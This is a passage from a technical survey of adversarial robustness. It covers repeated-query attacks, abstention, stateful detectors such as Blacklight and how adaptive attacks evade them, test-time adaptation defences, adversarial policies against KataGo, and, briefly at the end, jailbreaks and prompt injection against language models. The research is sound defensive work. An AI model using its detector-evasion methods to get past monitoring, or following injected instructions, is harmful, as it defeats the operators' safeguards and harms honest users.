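The attacker can also shorten the search by perturbing the photographs. The PGD-trained network misclassified 35.8% of the PGD images built on an independently trained copy, so an attacker without its parameters needs about 3 such images. With the parameters, 20-step PGD succeeds on 54.2% of images and takes about 2 tries on average. Against the ordinary network, the same attack succeeds on 96.5% of images and takes about 1 try. If the attacker can repeat a success, PGD training therefore delays the attack by about one query.

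An attacker with a full copy of the network can do all this searching offline, so the first query they send to the real system is already known to cause a mistake.

### Certificates, abstention and randomness

A certificate of robustness offers no protection on an image that the network already gets wrong. The verifiably robust network on RobustBench has a natural accuracy of 44.73%, so an attacker finds a mistake in about 2 tries. Stability can even help the attacker, because if the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball around a photograph, every slightly altered copy within that ball is misclassified too.

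Allowing a network to abstain, or refuse to answer, lowers r, which now counts only wrong answers. Suppose the network with 2% error abstains on three quarters of the photographs it would have got wrong. Its error falls to 0.5%, so the attacker needs 200 tries instead of 50 to find a mistake, but the error rate over 10,000 queries is still 98%.

To be safe from repetition, such a network would have to give no wrong answers. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) announced a contest that sets this standard. Defenders build a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain", and it must never give a wrong answer on an unambiguous picture of a bird or a bicycle. Attackers may submit any picture and don't have to start from a given image or stay within a norm ball. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules let the model abstain on at most 20%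 of a fixed set of eligible images. The contest's dataset includes only photographs on which all the human labellers agreed.

Randomizing the network's answers doesn't remove the weakness either, if the probabilities stay fixed. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a cat "dog" 70% of the time and "cat" 30% of the time. An attacker who keeps repeating that photograph gets a long-run error rate of 70%. Whenever a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the right one has a probability below one half. Goodfellow concludes that a single such photograph lets the attacker push the long-run error rate above 50%.

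The attack does become more complicated. The first mistake may be on a photograph that the network gets right 95% of the time, so submitting it again would succeed on only 5% of queries. The attacker therefore has to estimate each photograph's error rate and decide when to stop looking for a higher one.

Randomness can help an attacker who needs only one success. If a randomized network has a 5% chance of misclassifying a photograph on each query, submitting that photograph 50 times has a 92% chance of producing at least one error. A deterministic network that always gave the more likely answer would classify it correctly every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) found that randomness can directly increase vulnerability to an attacker who repeats queries and is often unnecessary for robustness, and it recommends avoiding randomness whenever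 possible.

Random outputs can still force attacks that search using the network's scores to make more queries. The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) randomly rescales the raw scores, and an adaptive attacker repeats each query and averages the results. The attacker's estimate of the loss followed the true loss closely with 100 repetitions but still diverged significantly with 20, so such an attack needs about 100 times as many queries. The test set attack doesn't need these repetitions because it uses only the final answer, which stays the same when every score is multiplied by the same positive number.

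### Attackers who need a particular mistake

In a targeted attack, only one wrong class is useful, so what matters is the share of inputs that the network mistakes for that class. Averaged over the K classes, this share is r/K. For the CIFAR-10 example it is 0.02/10 = 0.002, so the attacker needs 500 tries on average to find a useful mistake. Repeating that mistake for the rest of 10,000 queries gives an error rate of 95%.

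A speech recogniser has a separate "class" for every possible sentence. An ordinary recording has a negligible chance of being transcribed as the attacker's chosen sentence, so Goodfellow considers the test set attack ineffective against speech recognisers, even undefended ones.

The 50% floor for random models also disappears. If the target class is the likeliest of K answers, its probability is at least 1/K and may be no higher. With ten classes, a sufficiently uncertain model could limit the attacker to about one success in ten.

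Dividing by K can overstate the protection when any of several answers would suit the attacker. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a secure building with a face-recognition system. The system must mistake the intruder for someone with access, but it may not matter whom. If a tenth of the people in the database have access, it is far easier to find a mistake that matches the intruder to any one of them than to one particular employee.

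### When repetition is practical

The formula assumes that the attacker can probe the model freely, choose the input and benefit from any mistake. Goodfellow uses two examples to show how much these conditions vary.

In one scenario, attackers try to enter a secure building wearing glasses whose frames carry a pattern designed to fool face recognition. A guard photographs each visitor, and the system checks whether the face belongs to someone with access. A rejected intruder may be arrested, and repeated attempts in different glasses make arrest even more likely. The expectimax metric is useful here because it measures the share of people who could get in with the right glasses, and a low share discourages anyone from trying.

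This changes if the attackers can buy the same system and test it at home. They can look for a person and a pair of glasses that work reliably together, and send only that person. The error rate still matters because the group is limited in size. If glasses work for one person in 1,000, a group of 20 has a 2% chance of including such a person. If they work for one in ten, the chance is 88%.

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the glasses are a realistic threat. An intruder who has to pass a guard would prefer a good prosthetic disguise that fools the guard too, especially if the guard compares the visitor with the photograph the system returns. They find it more plausible that a group of banned people wants to get any one member past an automatic camera. The group can choose which member to send and which disguise to use, so an average over random faces would understate the risk.

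Goodfellow's other example is a detector of fake images and videos that is right 99% of the time. If it misses 1% of fakes, an attacker needs to try about 100 different fakes on average to find one that passes, and trying 300 gives a 95% chance of finding one. The attacker can upload them from anonymous accounts and see which ones the detector flags. Many different images would work for someone who wants to damage a political cause. The attacker then distributes the fake that passed, which may be more credible with the detector's approval than if there had been no detector.

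| Situation | Cheap probing | Choice of input | Useful mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded entrance, attempts in person | No, failure risks arrest | The group's own faces, with any glasses | Only a match with someone who has access |
| Guarded entrance, attackers own a copy | Yes, offline | The group's own faces, with any glasses | Only a match with someone who has access |
| Fake-image detector | Yes, if accounts are easy to open | Any damaging image | Any fake that passes |

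The detector example depends on anonymous accounts. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban people the first time they upload a prohibited image, which would make probing difficult again. But a fake can do damage without repeated queries, because a single approved image can reach millions of people.

Some people already search for mistakes this way. Gilmer and colleagues collected posts by users of Not Hotdog, a smartphone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Users with no apparent expertise had fooled it with ordinary objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, and with a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

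### Fewer mistakes or mistakes that are harder to exploit

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that designers should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it raises natural error. They also argued that a classifier should be easier to attack if it misclassifies a larger volume of the possible inputs. They therefore advised reducing both natural error and the volume of errors.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in a separate subsection of the same paper. He argued that the volume of errors usually doesn't matter. FGSM produces one point for each image, and these points together have no volume, yet most undefended networks misclassify most of them. An attacker can compute such a point directly instead of finding it by chance. Goodfellow wanted researchers to ask how easy the errors are to find, whether different networks share them and whether an attacker can repeat them. In his lecture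 he added two more questions, how valuable the errors are to the attacker and how confidently the network makes them.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether an attacker can repeat a mistake. If not, halving natural error from 2% to 1% halves the number of mistakes in 10,000 queries, from 200 to 100. If the attacker can repeat one, the number falls only from about 9,950 to about 9,900. Lower error makes the first mistake take longer to find, which helps if the number of queries is small, but it doesn't limit the damage afterward. Goodfellow therefore wants models that change between queries, so that an old mistake stops working.

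Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment on an artificial high-dimensional dataset in which an adversary could reliably find errors even in a network with test error below 10⁻⁸. A test set attacker would need more than 100 million draws on average, so low test error defeats that attack in practice, but it didn't stop an adversary with a better search method. However, the networks' ℓ2 robustness was already close to the best possible for their test error, so the only way to improve it much was to reduce test error further.

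Goodfellow also doubts that r can fall far enough. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, given that some inputs don't determine their labels. He expects it to be well above 10⁻⁴ for many tasks, in which case no deterministic classifier could be reasonably secure. This argument is weaker than the formula, because some of the inputs that contribute to the Bayes error matter little for security. If a blurred photograph might show a cat or a dog, a defender can abstain on it, and an attacker gains little from a "mistake" that people would also make. For this or a similar reason, the contest of Brown and colleagues covers only unambiguous pictures.

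Goodfellow would settle the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy by estimating how often a deployed system will face an attacker. Of the two versions of the wide MIT network, the PGD-trained one has higher overall accuracy if more than about 16% of inputs come from a PGD attacker who stays within the norm ball. If the attackers use the test set attack instead, both versions fail on almost every attacked input. The version with ordinary training then has higher overall accuracy at any realistic rate of attack, because it makes fewer mistakes on the other inputs.

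### Searching a whole space of scenes

A defender could also train against the true worst case by searching all possible inputs instead of a small ball around each photograph. The usual obstacle is that somebody has to label every input the search produces, which is why Goodfellow defended norm balls. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) avoid hand labeling by using procedural generators, programs that build a scene from a list of numbers and output both the image and its correct label. The numbers control things like lighting, the shapes and positions of objects, and a person's pose.

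Write u for a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and ℓ(θ, u) for the network's error on the scene that u produces. The quantity to minimise is

$$W(\theta) = \sup_{u \in [0,1]^d} \ell(\theta,u)$$

where "sup" is the supremum, which here means the largest error over all possible scenes. The expectation has disappeared, so the adversary chooses the whole input. For a fixed network, W(θ) is also the most that an attacker who can submit any generated scene could gain from each repetition. It varies continuously in these tasks, unlike the all-or-nothing error of a classifier, so it can rank imperfect networks.

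The measure makes sense only if every scene is solvable. Otherwise the search would find a scene in which, for example, only a chair's legs are visible and nobody could tell what the object is. Nugent and Deng's generators therefore place objects so that they don't hide one another too much. The four generators have 13 to 69 parameters each. One makes scenes for predicting the angle of a curved surface at each pixel, two for predicting which pixels belong to a chair, and one for predicting the positions of a person's joints.

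Their training method, Simple-PAT (unrelated to the probabilistic PAT of Zhang and colleagues), works as follows:

1. Run 16 separate searches, each of which draws 14 scenes from its own bell-shaped distribution over the parameters. Add 32 scenes drawn uniformly at random, for a batch of 256.
2. Measure the network's error on every scene, and update the network on the whole batch.
3. Move each search's distribution towards the scenes with the highest errors.
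4. Every 40 steps, replace the weakest quarter of the searches. A search is weak if it finds low errors or stays close to another search.

The comparison networks trained on uniformly random scenes, in some cases with extra weight on the hardest scenes in each batch. Nugent and Deng trained five networks with each of five methods and attacked every network with 2 million queries. They then tested each network on the worst scenes found for all the others, which pooled 50 million queries. The table compares Simple-PAT with the stronger version of plain uniform training. Lower is better, and each figure is an average over five networks:

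| Task | Uniform, worst of 65,536 random scenes | Uniform, worst found by search | Simple-PAT, worst found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface angle | 5.5° | 43.4° | 16.0° |
| Chair, 13 parameters (cross-entropy) | 0.004 | 4.77 | 0.72 |
| Chair, 69 parameters (cross-entropy) | 0.016 | 2.50 | 0.81 |
| Joint position | 114 mm | 569 mm | 320 mm |

The gap between the first two columns is directly relevant to the Gilmer and Goodfellow dispute. A test set attacker with 65,536 random scenes would have found nothing close to the failures that the search found. A large random test can therefore miss rare errors that an attacker can find by searching systematically.

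On average, Simple-PAT reduced the worst error found by a factor of 3.15 compared with uniform training, and by a factor of 2.63 compared with the best other method for each task. Every Simple-PAT network had a lower worst error than every network trained another way. But the median error rose from 16.1 to 26.9 mm for joints and from 0.9° to 1.7° for surface angles.

These worst cases are only the worst that the search found. On the 69-parameter chair task, attacking each Simple-PAT network separately gave an average worst error of 0.35, and adding the scenes found for other networks raised it to 0.81. The average increase per network (a geometric mean) was a factor of 2.65, compared with at most 1.58 for the other training methods. Simple-PAT trains against the same family of search that supplies half of the test queries, so some of its apparent advantage may come from failures that this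 search misses. Consistent with this, the pooled test reduced its lead over the best other method on that task from a factor of 4.95 to 2.74, and a stronger search might reduce it further.

The search also missed the worst case when Nugent and Deng tested SAM 3, a large segmentation model that had not trained on their scenes. On the 13-parameter chair task, a search with a million queries found a worst loss of 2.98, but one of the 65,536 random scenes had a loss of 3.29.

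The chair results also show why the worst-case loss isn't enough to judge a network. A network that gave every pixel a 50% chance of being part of a chair would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693, on every scene. It would be useless, yet its worst case would be better than Simple-PAT's average of 0.72 or 0.81. Simple-PAT's median loss is below 0.0001, so it has clearly learned the task, but minimising W(θ) doesn't by itself require learning the task.

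The networks were small, with 5 to 8 million parameters, and Nugent and Deng tested them only on scenes from the generators used in training. The experiment doesn't show how they would perform on real photographs or on scenes the generators can't produce. It also didn't include a network trained on norm-ball perturbations, so it can't show how much better a search over whole scenes is than PGD training. Simple-PAT reduces the error within the generated scenes, but an attacker who finds the worst scene for a fixed network can still submit it on every query, causing a joint error of about 32 cm each time instead of 57 cm.

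## Defences that change between queries

A fixed model gives the same answer, or the same mix of answers, every time it receives the same input, so an attacker who finds an input it gets wrong can keep submitting it. Goodfellow calls such a model a "sitting duck" and argues that models will have to keep changing after deployment. His example, the memorisation defence, is deliberately too simple for real use. Other researchers have built more practical dynamic defences, but most of the reported gains shrank or disappeared under attacks designed for those defences.

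### Refusing repeated inputs

The memorisation defence stores every input it receives and abstains whenever the same input comes back. Only a new input can then cause an error. A new test photograph does so with probability r, the natural error, so the average error rate can't exceed r. With r = 2% and 10,000 queries, the expected results are:

| Attacker's behaviour | Fixed deterministic model | Memorisation defence |
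|---|---|---|
| Submits only new photographs | 200 errors | 200 errors |
| Repeats the first mistake | About 9,950 errors | 1 error, about 9,950 abstentions |

Even a fixed model with random answers can't match this, since repetition can still push its error rate above 50%. Goodfellow concludes that a simple dynamic defence can beat every fixed one against this attack. (A fixed model that abstained on everything would also make no errors, but it would be useless.)

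If the model isn't allowed to abstain, it can assign a random class to a repeated input. With ten classes, an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer gets it on 10% of repeats. This doesn't help against an attacker who wants any mistake, since a random answer is wrong 90% of the time.

Goodfellow describes three ways in which the defence fails:

- Near-duplicates get past it. Raising any two of a CIFAR-10 photograph's 3,072 values by one level gives about 4.7 million different versions, and the network will probably misclassify most of them too. The defence could reject approximate matches as well, but the attacker could then make larger changes.
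- Honest users repeat each other's queries. If 1,000 people receive the same newsletter and each of their mail programs asks a spam filter about it, the filter abstains 999 times. Benchmarks hide this cost because their test sets contain almost no exact duplicates.
- An attacker with a copy of the model can collect mistakes offline. At r = 2%, finding 10,000 different mistakes takes about 500,000 photographs. The attacker then submits each mistake once, for an error rate of 100%.

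Goodfellow hopes that future models will change so unpredictably that a stolen copy goes out of date. He doubts that this will be enough on its own and compares robustness to a logical AND, which fails if any part is missing. The other parts might include abstaining near the boundary between classes, asking people to label suspicious inputs, and limiting each user's queries. With a limit of ten queries, a test set attacker has only an 18% chance of finding a mistake by the network with 2% error.

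### Detecting an attack from its query history

Rejecting approximate matches requires a way to measure similarity. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, developed one to catch attackers who want to perturb a particular image but can see only the model's answers. Such attackers usually send thousands of slightly different versions of the image to learn which changes help. The detector works as follows:

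1. A neural network, the encoder, turns each query into a list of 256 numbers. Similar-looking images get similar lists.
2. The detector computes the average distance between the new query and the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the service can ban the account, and the detector clears the account's history.

The detector's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images. Two existing attacks succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 288 detections per adversarial example and the other 6,377. The attacker would need a new account after each detection. The best adaptive attack used a second neural network to disguise each query. It succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections.

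These numbers depend heavily on how many queries an attack makes. The 288 detections came from about 14,700 queries, or one detection for every 51. The detector can't flag anything until it has 50 earlier queries to compare, so each new account lets the attacker make about 50 queries without being detected. An attack that makes fewer queries therefore needs fewer accounts, even if it does nothing to hide.

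The detector also does little against the test set attack. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who will accept any error would need only about 13 images to find one, because their classifier is 92% accurate. Those images needn't resemble one another. After finding an error, the attacker can repeat it up to about 50 times from each new account.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem of multiple accounts by keeping one record for all users, and it replaces the encoder with fingerprints. It rounds the pixel values coarsely and divides the image into overlapping runs of values, 3,053 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. It turns each run into a hash, a short code from which the original values are impractical to recover, and keeps 50 of the hashes as the fingerprint. A small change to the image affects few runs, so most of the fingerprint survives. If more than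 25 hashes match those of an earlier query, the service rejects the new query. An exact copy has an identical fingerprint, so Blacklight is in effect a memorisation defence that also matches near-copies.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four datasets. It detected every attack, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries when the service rejected flagged queries. On CIFAR-10, the same attacks succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the 2019 detector if the attacker continued with new accounts. That detector flagged fewer than 2% of the queries, as expected if it starts again after every 50 queries or so.

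Another test of Blacklight was less reassuring. It simulated an attacker who somehow knows the exact gradient at every query and therefore needs very few queries. Blacklight missed 19% of the attacks when this attacker imitated PGD.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues found a more practical weakness. Each rejection reveals that a query was too similar to an earlier one, so an attacker can make later queries different enough to pass but still similar enough to be useful. On CIFAR-10, six attacks adapted in this way succeeded against Blacklight on 81% to 99% of images, compared with 0% for the unmodified versions.

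Blacklight didn't make the attacks expensive either. One attack took about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 network and about 1,500 against Blacklight. The extra queries would cost less than a dollar at typical commercial prices. The largest extra cost Feng and colleagues found was about $18, for an attack on ImageNet.

Newer attacks defeated the 2019 detector just by using fewer queries. They succeeded on 98% to 100% of images with 2 to 21 accounts. The 2-account attack used the model's probabilities, which the 2019 tests had not allowed. The two attacks most comparable to those from 2019 used only the final labels and aimed at a particular wrong class. They needed 19 and 21 accounts, compared with 97 for the best attack in 2019, although they used a different norm for perturbations.

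Stricter detection helps only a little. Raising Blacklight's similarity threshold increased its false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of about a million honest images, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. At a 0.9% rate, a service with ten million honest queries a day would reject 90,000 of them. The true figure could be higher, because the tests used mostly different photographs, whereas real users often upload the same popular image. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rates that a general class of such detectors can reach, and analyses how the trade-off with false alarms affects an attack's progress.

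Feng and colleagues also considered hiding the rejections by returning random labels, as in Goodfellow's version of memorisation without abstention. An attacker could still look for randomness in the answers. Worse, submitting an unperturbed photograph twice could produce a wrong label, so the defence would create the kind of mistake it was meant to prevent.

All these experiments measure how often an attacker can find a perturbation, not how often the attacker can repeat a known error. To repeat an error against Blacklight, an attacker would need many versions of one misclassified photograph that still fool the network but whose fingerprints don't match each other. The high success rates suggest this is possible but don't measure it.

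### Networks that adapt before they answer

A defence can also adjust the network itself. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2021) proposed Dent, short for defensive entropy minimisation, which updates a trained network on each batch of inputs before making predictions. The attacker has to submit an image before the update, so the defender moves last.

The correct labels aren't available at this stage, so Dent can't reduce the cross-entropy loss. It instead reduces the entropy of the network's predictions, which measures how uncertain they are:

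$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. Reducing entropy therefore makes the network more confident, whether or not it is right.

Dent changes only a small share of the parameters, those that rescale and shift values in the batch normalisation layers. The main version takes 30 gradient steps on a batch of 128 images and applies the same changes to every image. A second version, Dent+, gives each image its own changes and takes six steps. Both versions reset to the original parameters before each new batch.

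On a 2019 CIFAR-10 network, Dent raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 74.7%, and Dent+ raised it to 82.3%. The top network on RobustBench, whose rules exclude Dent, has only 73.71%. Such a large gain without new training data is suspicious. AutoAttack's gradient methods assume a fixed network, so each step against Dent uses a gradient from before the latest update.

Wang and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks. In the first, they ran AutoAttack on the original network and submitted the resulting images to Dent. An adversarially trained network had 42.0% accuracy on these images without Dent and 50.0% with it. The second attack mixed adversarial and ordinary images in the same batch, and Dent still improved accuracy on the adversarial ones, given enough steps. Neither attack accounted for Dent's updates when computing the gradient.

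*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) found a flaw in evaluations of similar defences that also affects the first test. When AutoAttack fails on an image, its standard software returns the original, so many of the "attacked" images may be unaltered. When it succeeds, it doesn't try to make the network more confident in the wrong answer, so a slight change to the network may reverse the error. For a defence based on a neural ODE, images transferred from AutoAttack gave 60.9% robust accuracy, an apparent gain of 7 points over the original network. Images transferred from an attack that kept maximising the loss gave 52.2%, a drop of almost 2 points.

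Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that adapt an image or network during classification. Dent was not among them. These are six of the results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| What the defence does before answering | Computation | Reported | Re-test | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the first answer more confident | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Raises the loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
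| Makes the image look unattacked to a second network | 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restores natural structure, using other images for comparison | 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Alters the image until transformed copies get similar answers | 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

All nine papers overestimated how robust their defences were. Four of the defences, including the neural ODE, made an already robust network slightly weaker. The generative model gave an undefended network some robustness, but less than PGD training had given the 2017 MIT network, and it took 176 times the computation. The defence in the first row could not have worked even in principle, because making a network more confident in its answer only makes the gradient harder to use, without changing the answer.

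Eight of the nine defences use only the input image, sometimes with added randomness. They map each image to the same answer or the same probability distribution over answers, so they are fixed models and remain vulnerable to the test set attack. Dent's answers also depend on the other images in the batch, but its updates are deterministic and it keeps no memory between batches, so an attacker who finds a batch that causes an error can resubmit the whole batch and get the same error. Wang and colleagues say that an attacker never hits the same defence twice, but they tested Dent with a fixed set of images, which excludes this attack.

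### A guarantee with the right to abstain

A transductive learner receives all the test inputs, without labels, before it answers any of them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser et al., 2020) showed that if such a learner may abstain, it can have a guarantee against test inputs that an adversary chooses freely, not just from within a norm ball.

The idea is to look for disagreement between classifiers:

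1. Choose a classifier h, from a given family, that gets every training example right.
2. Look for a rival in the same family that also gets every training example right but disagrees with h on many test inputs.
3. Abstain on the inputs where they disagree, and repeat until no such rival remains.

Suppose the true labelling rule belongs to the family. It labels every training example correctly, so if h were wrong on many of the remaining test inputs, the true rule would be a rival and the search would have continued. The learner can therefore make only a few errors on the inputs it answers.

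Honest users are also unlikely to see many abstentions. The learner abstains only where h and a rival disagree, and they never disagree on a training example. Honest test inputs come from the same source as the training examples, so disagreement should be rare on them too. *Beyond Perturbations* makes this precise by pooling equal numbers of training and honest test examples, then dividing them at random. If a rule would reject ten examples in the pool, the chance that all ten land in the test half is at most 1/2¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. The full proof has to cover every rule the learner might choose, so it needs a family of limited complexity.

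The same argument applies when an attacker repeats one mistake. If the test set contains 10,000 copies of an input that h misclassifies, the true rule disagrees with h on all 10,000, so the search can't end until the learner abstains on that input. The attacker can cause errors on only a small share of the test set, although one error may be enough for someone who wants a fake image approved.

The conditions are hard to meet with deep networks. A network large enough to fit arbitrary labels can agree with h on the training examples and disagree with it almost anywhere else, so the learner might abstain on nearly everything. The service also has to collect all the inputs before answering, which doesn't suit a face-recognition gate or a spam filter.

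Practical transductive defences adapt or retrain a neural network on the test inputs, without the proof. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) examines several of them, including Dent, and reports that attacks designed to anticipate the retraining broke defences that had withstood AutoAttack. Dent's high scores are therefore poor evidence that moving last protects the defender, since an attacker who knows how the defence updates can prepare for the network it is likely to produce.

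### When one input affects another's answer

For a fixed model, the expectimax metric also covers jointly planned perturbations, because each one can affect only one answer. If the model processes the images jointly, the error on image i depends on every perturbation in the batch:

$$e_i(x_1+\delta_1,\; x_2+\delta_2,\; \ldots,\; x_n+\delta_n)$$

Testing image i while leaving the other images unaltered then no longer reveals the worst case.

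Suppose a classifier receives 20 numbers, subtracts their average from each, and labels each number by the sign of the result. Ten of the numbers are 1 and ten are −1, and their signs are the correct labels. Changing any single number by up to 0.9 causes no error. If a 1 falls to 0.1, for example, the average falls from 0 to −0.045, and the difference is still positive. Robust accuracy is therefore 100% when only one input is changed at a time.

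An attacker who can change all 20 numbers by up to 0.9 can lower eight of the positive ones to 0.1 and raise the other twelve. The average becomes 0.18, so the eight lowered numbers fall below it and get a negative answer. The joint error rate is 40%, although no change is larger than before. With a fixed boundary at zero, the same changes would cause no errors.

The attacker may not need to touch the victim's input. If 19 honest users submit nine 1s and ten −1s, one malicious user who can submit any number can raise the average to 1.2 by submitting 25. All nine honest positive inputs then get the wrong answer.

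*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu et al., 2023) demonstrated this kind of attack on real networks. Test-time adaptation adjusts a network to each batch of test images, which normally helps it cope with natural changes such as blur or bad weather. If a service puts several users' images in the same batch, one user can submit images that change how the network classifies everyone else's. The victims' own images need no adversarial perturbation. On ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with natural distortions, targeted attacks succeeded more than 92% of the time when malicious images made up 5% of the batch (10 in a batch of 200).

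Dent builds on the same kind of adaptation, but its mixed-batch test could not have revealed this problem because Wang and colleagues measured accuracy only on the adversarial images in each batch. Wu and colleagues looked at what happened to the other images. A defence could score well on the adversarial images while the attacker used it to harm honest users.

A service can prevent this by processing every input separately and resetting the network each time, but then the model is fixed again. If the service keeps a separate history for each account, a user can influence only their own account's history, though an attacker can open several accounts. Blacklight addresses this by sharing one record across accounts, but one user's queries can then block another's. An attacker who submits a public image first can make the service reject the same image from an honest user until the record is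 reset. Li and colleagues suggest resetting it every day or two.

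## Adversarial training of Go programs and language models

Researchers have trained Go programs and language models against adversaries, usually by repeatedly searching for new attacks instead of fixing a perturbation set in advance. With photographs, a norm ball limits how far the attacker can move from the original image, but a game of Go or a message to a chatbot has no original to measure from. The trained systems withstand the attacks they trained on, but new attacks often still beat them.

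### A weak player that beats KataGo

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program when researchers first attacked it, combines a neural network with a tree search. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the search explores how play could continue. Researchers measure search in visits per move. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

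KataGo learned by playing against itself, which already resembles adversarial training because each side profits from the other's mistakes. Idealised versions of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. The corresponding min-max objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{\pi} \Pr[\pi \text{ beats the program with parameters } \theta]$$

where π is any strategy that plays legal moves. The formula has no random starting point and no budget ε, so this is a true worst case. The rules of Go also decide who has won, so nobody has to worry that an attack has changed the correct label.

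In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial policy π against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving on to stronger ones with more search. The adversary learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, which let its search predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the weights.

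The first adversary, trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo, won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After KataGo was patched with a hand-written rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack. The new adversary, trained with 14% as much compute as KataGo, gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

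This adversary loses to human amateurs, so it wins by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing well. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The weakness can be exploited repeatedly, like a misclassified photograph in the test set attack, but the attacker repeats a strategy instead of an exact input.

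### Three defences for Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much compute as before, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network searching with 4,096 visits.

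Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo with more of this training, along with two other defences. One replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that doesn't build up its answer from small local patterns. The other, iterated adversarial training, alternated between defence and attack for nine rounds:

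1. Train the program on a mixture of games, 18% against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against the adversary stops rising.
2. Freeze the program and train the adversary against it, until the adversary wins most games or reaches a limit on compute.

The table shows how often adversaries won. For the iterated program, the old adversary is the one it had just trained against. In the other rows, it is the original cyclic adversary.

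| Defence | Old adversary | New adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-written positions | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits (December 2023 version), 56% at 65,536 visits (May 2024 version) |
| Nine rounds of iterated training | Under 5% at 256 visits | 81% at 512 visits, 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

More search helped the defended programs. FAR.AI, which ran the tests, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the 65% win rate in the first row fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. The two figures for iterated training come from different adversaries. The one that won 81% of games started from an early version of the original attacker and used less than 5% of the defended program's training compute, but it won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The one that won 42% was the last adversary from the nine rounds and had used 26% as much compute as the program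 it was attacking. Iterated training therefore increased the compute needed for a successful attack but did not prevent such attacks.

Nearly all the successful adversaries still captured a ring of stones. They varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, changes that make little difference to a human defender. The iterated program could beat every earlier adversary and still lose to the next variation, so it had apparently learned particular versions of the attack instead of how to defend a ring. The vision transformer also lost, so the weakness doesn't require a convolutional network.

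One adversary found a different weakness and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. According to a comment on the forum version of *Beyond the Board*, this rule almost never affects the right move, and KataGo's predictions ignore it. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than the cyclic weakness.

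In the iterated experiment, searching for attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest finding attacks with less compute, so that a program can train against many more of them. They also suggest dynamic defences and training against a population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of population training in a two-player game. Programs trained this way were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against every one of them.

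The Go results cover KataGo networks up to May 2024. KataGo's training project has continued since then and added a large new network in April 2026, so the win rates may not apply to current versions.

### The min-max objective over prompts

A large language model's input and output are sequences of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt x, the model assigns each possible answer y a probability p(y | x). Most of the research is on two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the model should refuse to give. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model processes for someone else.

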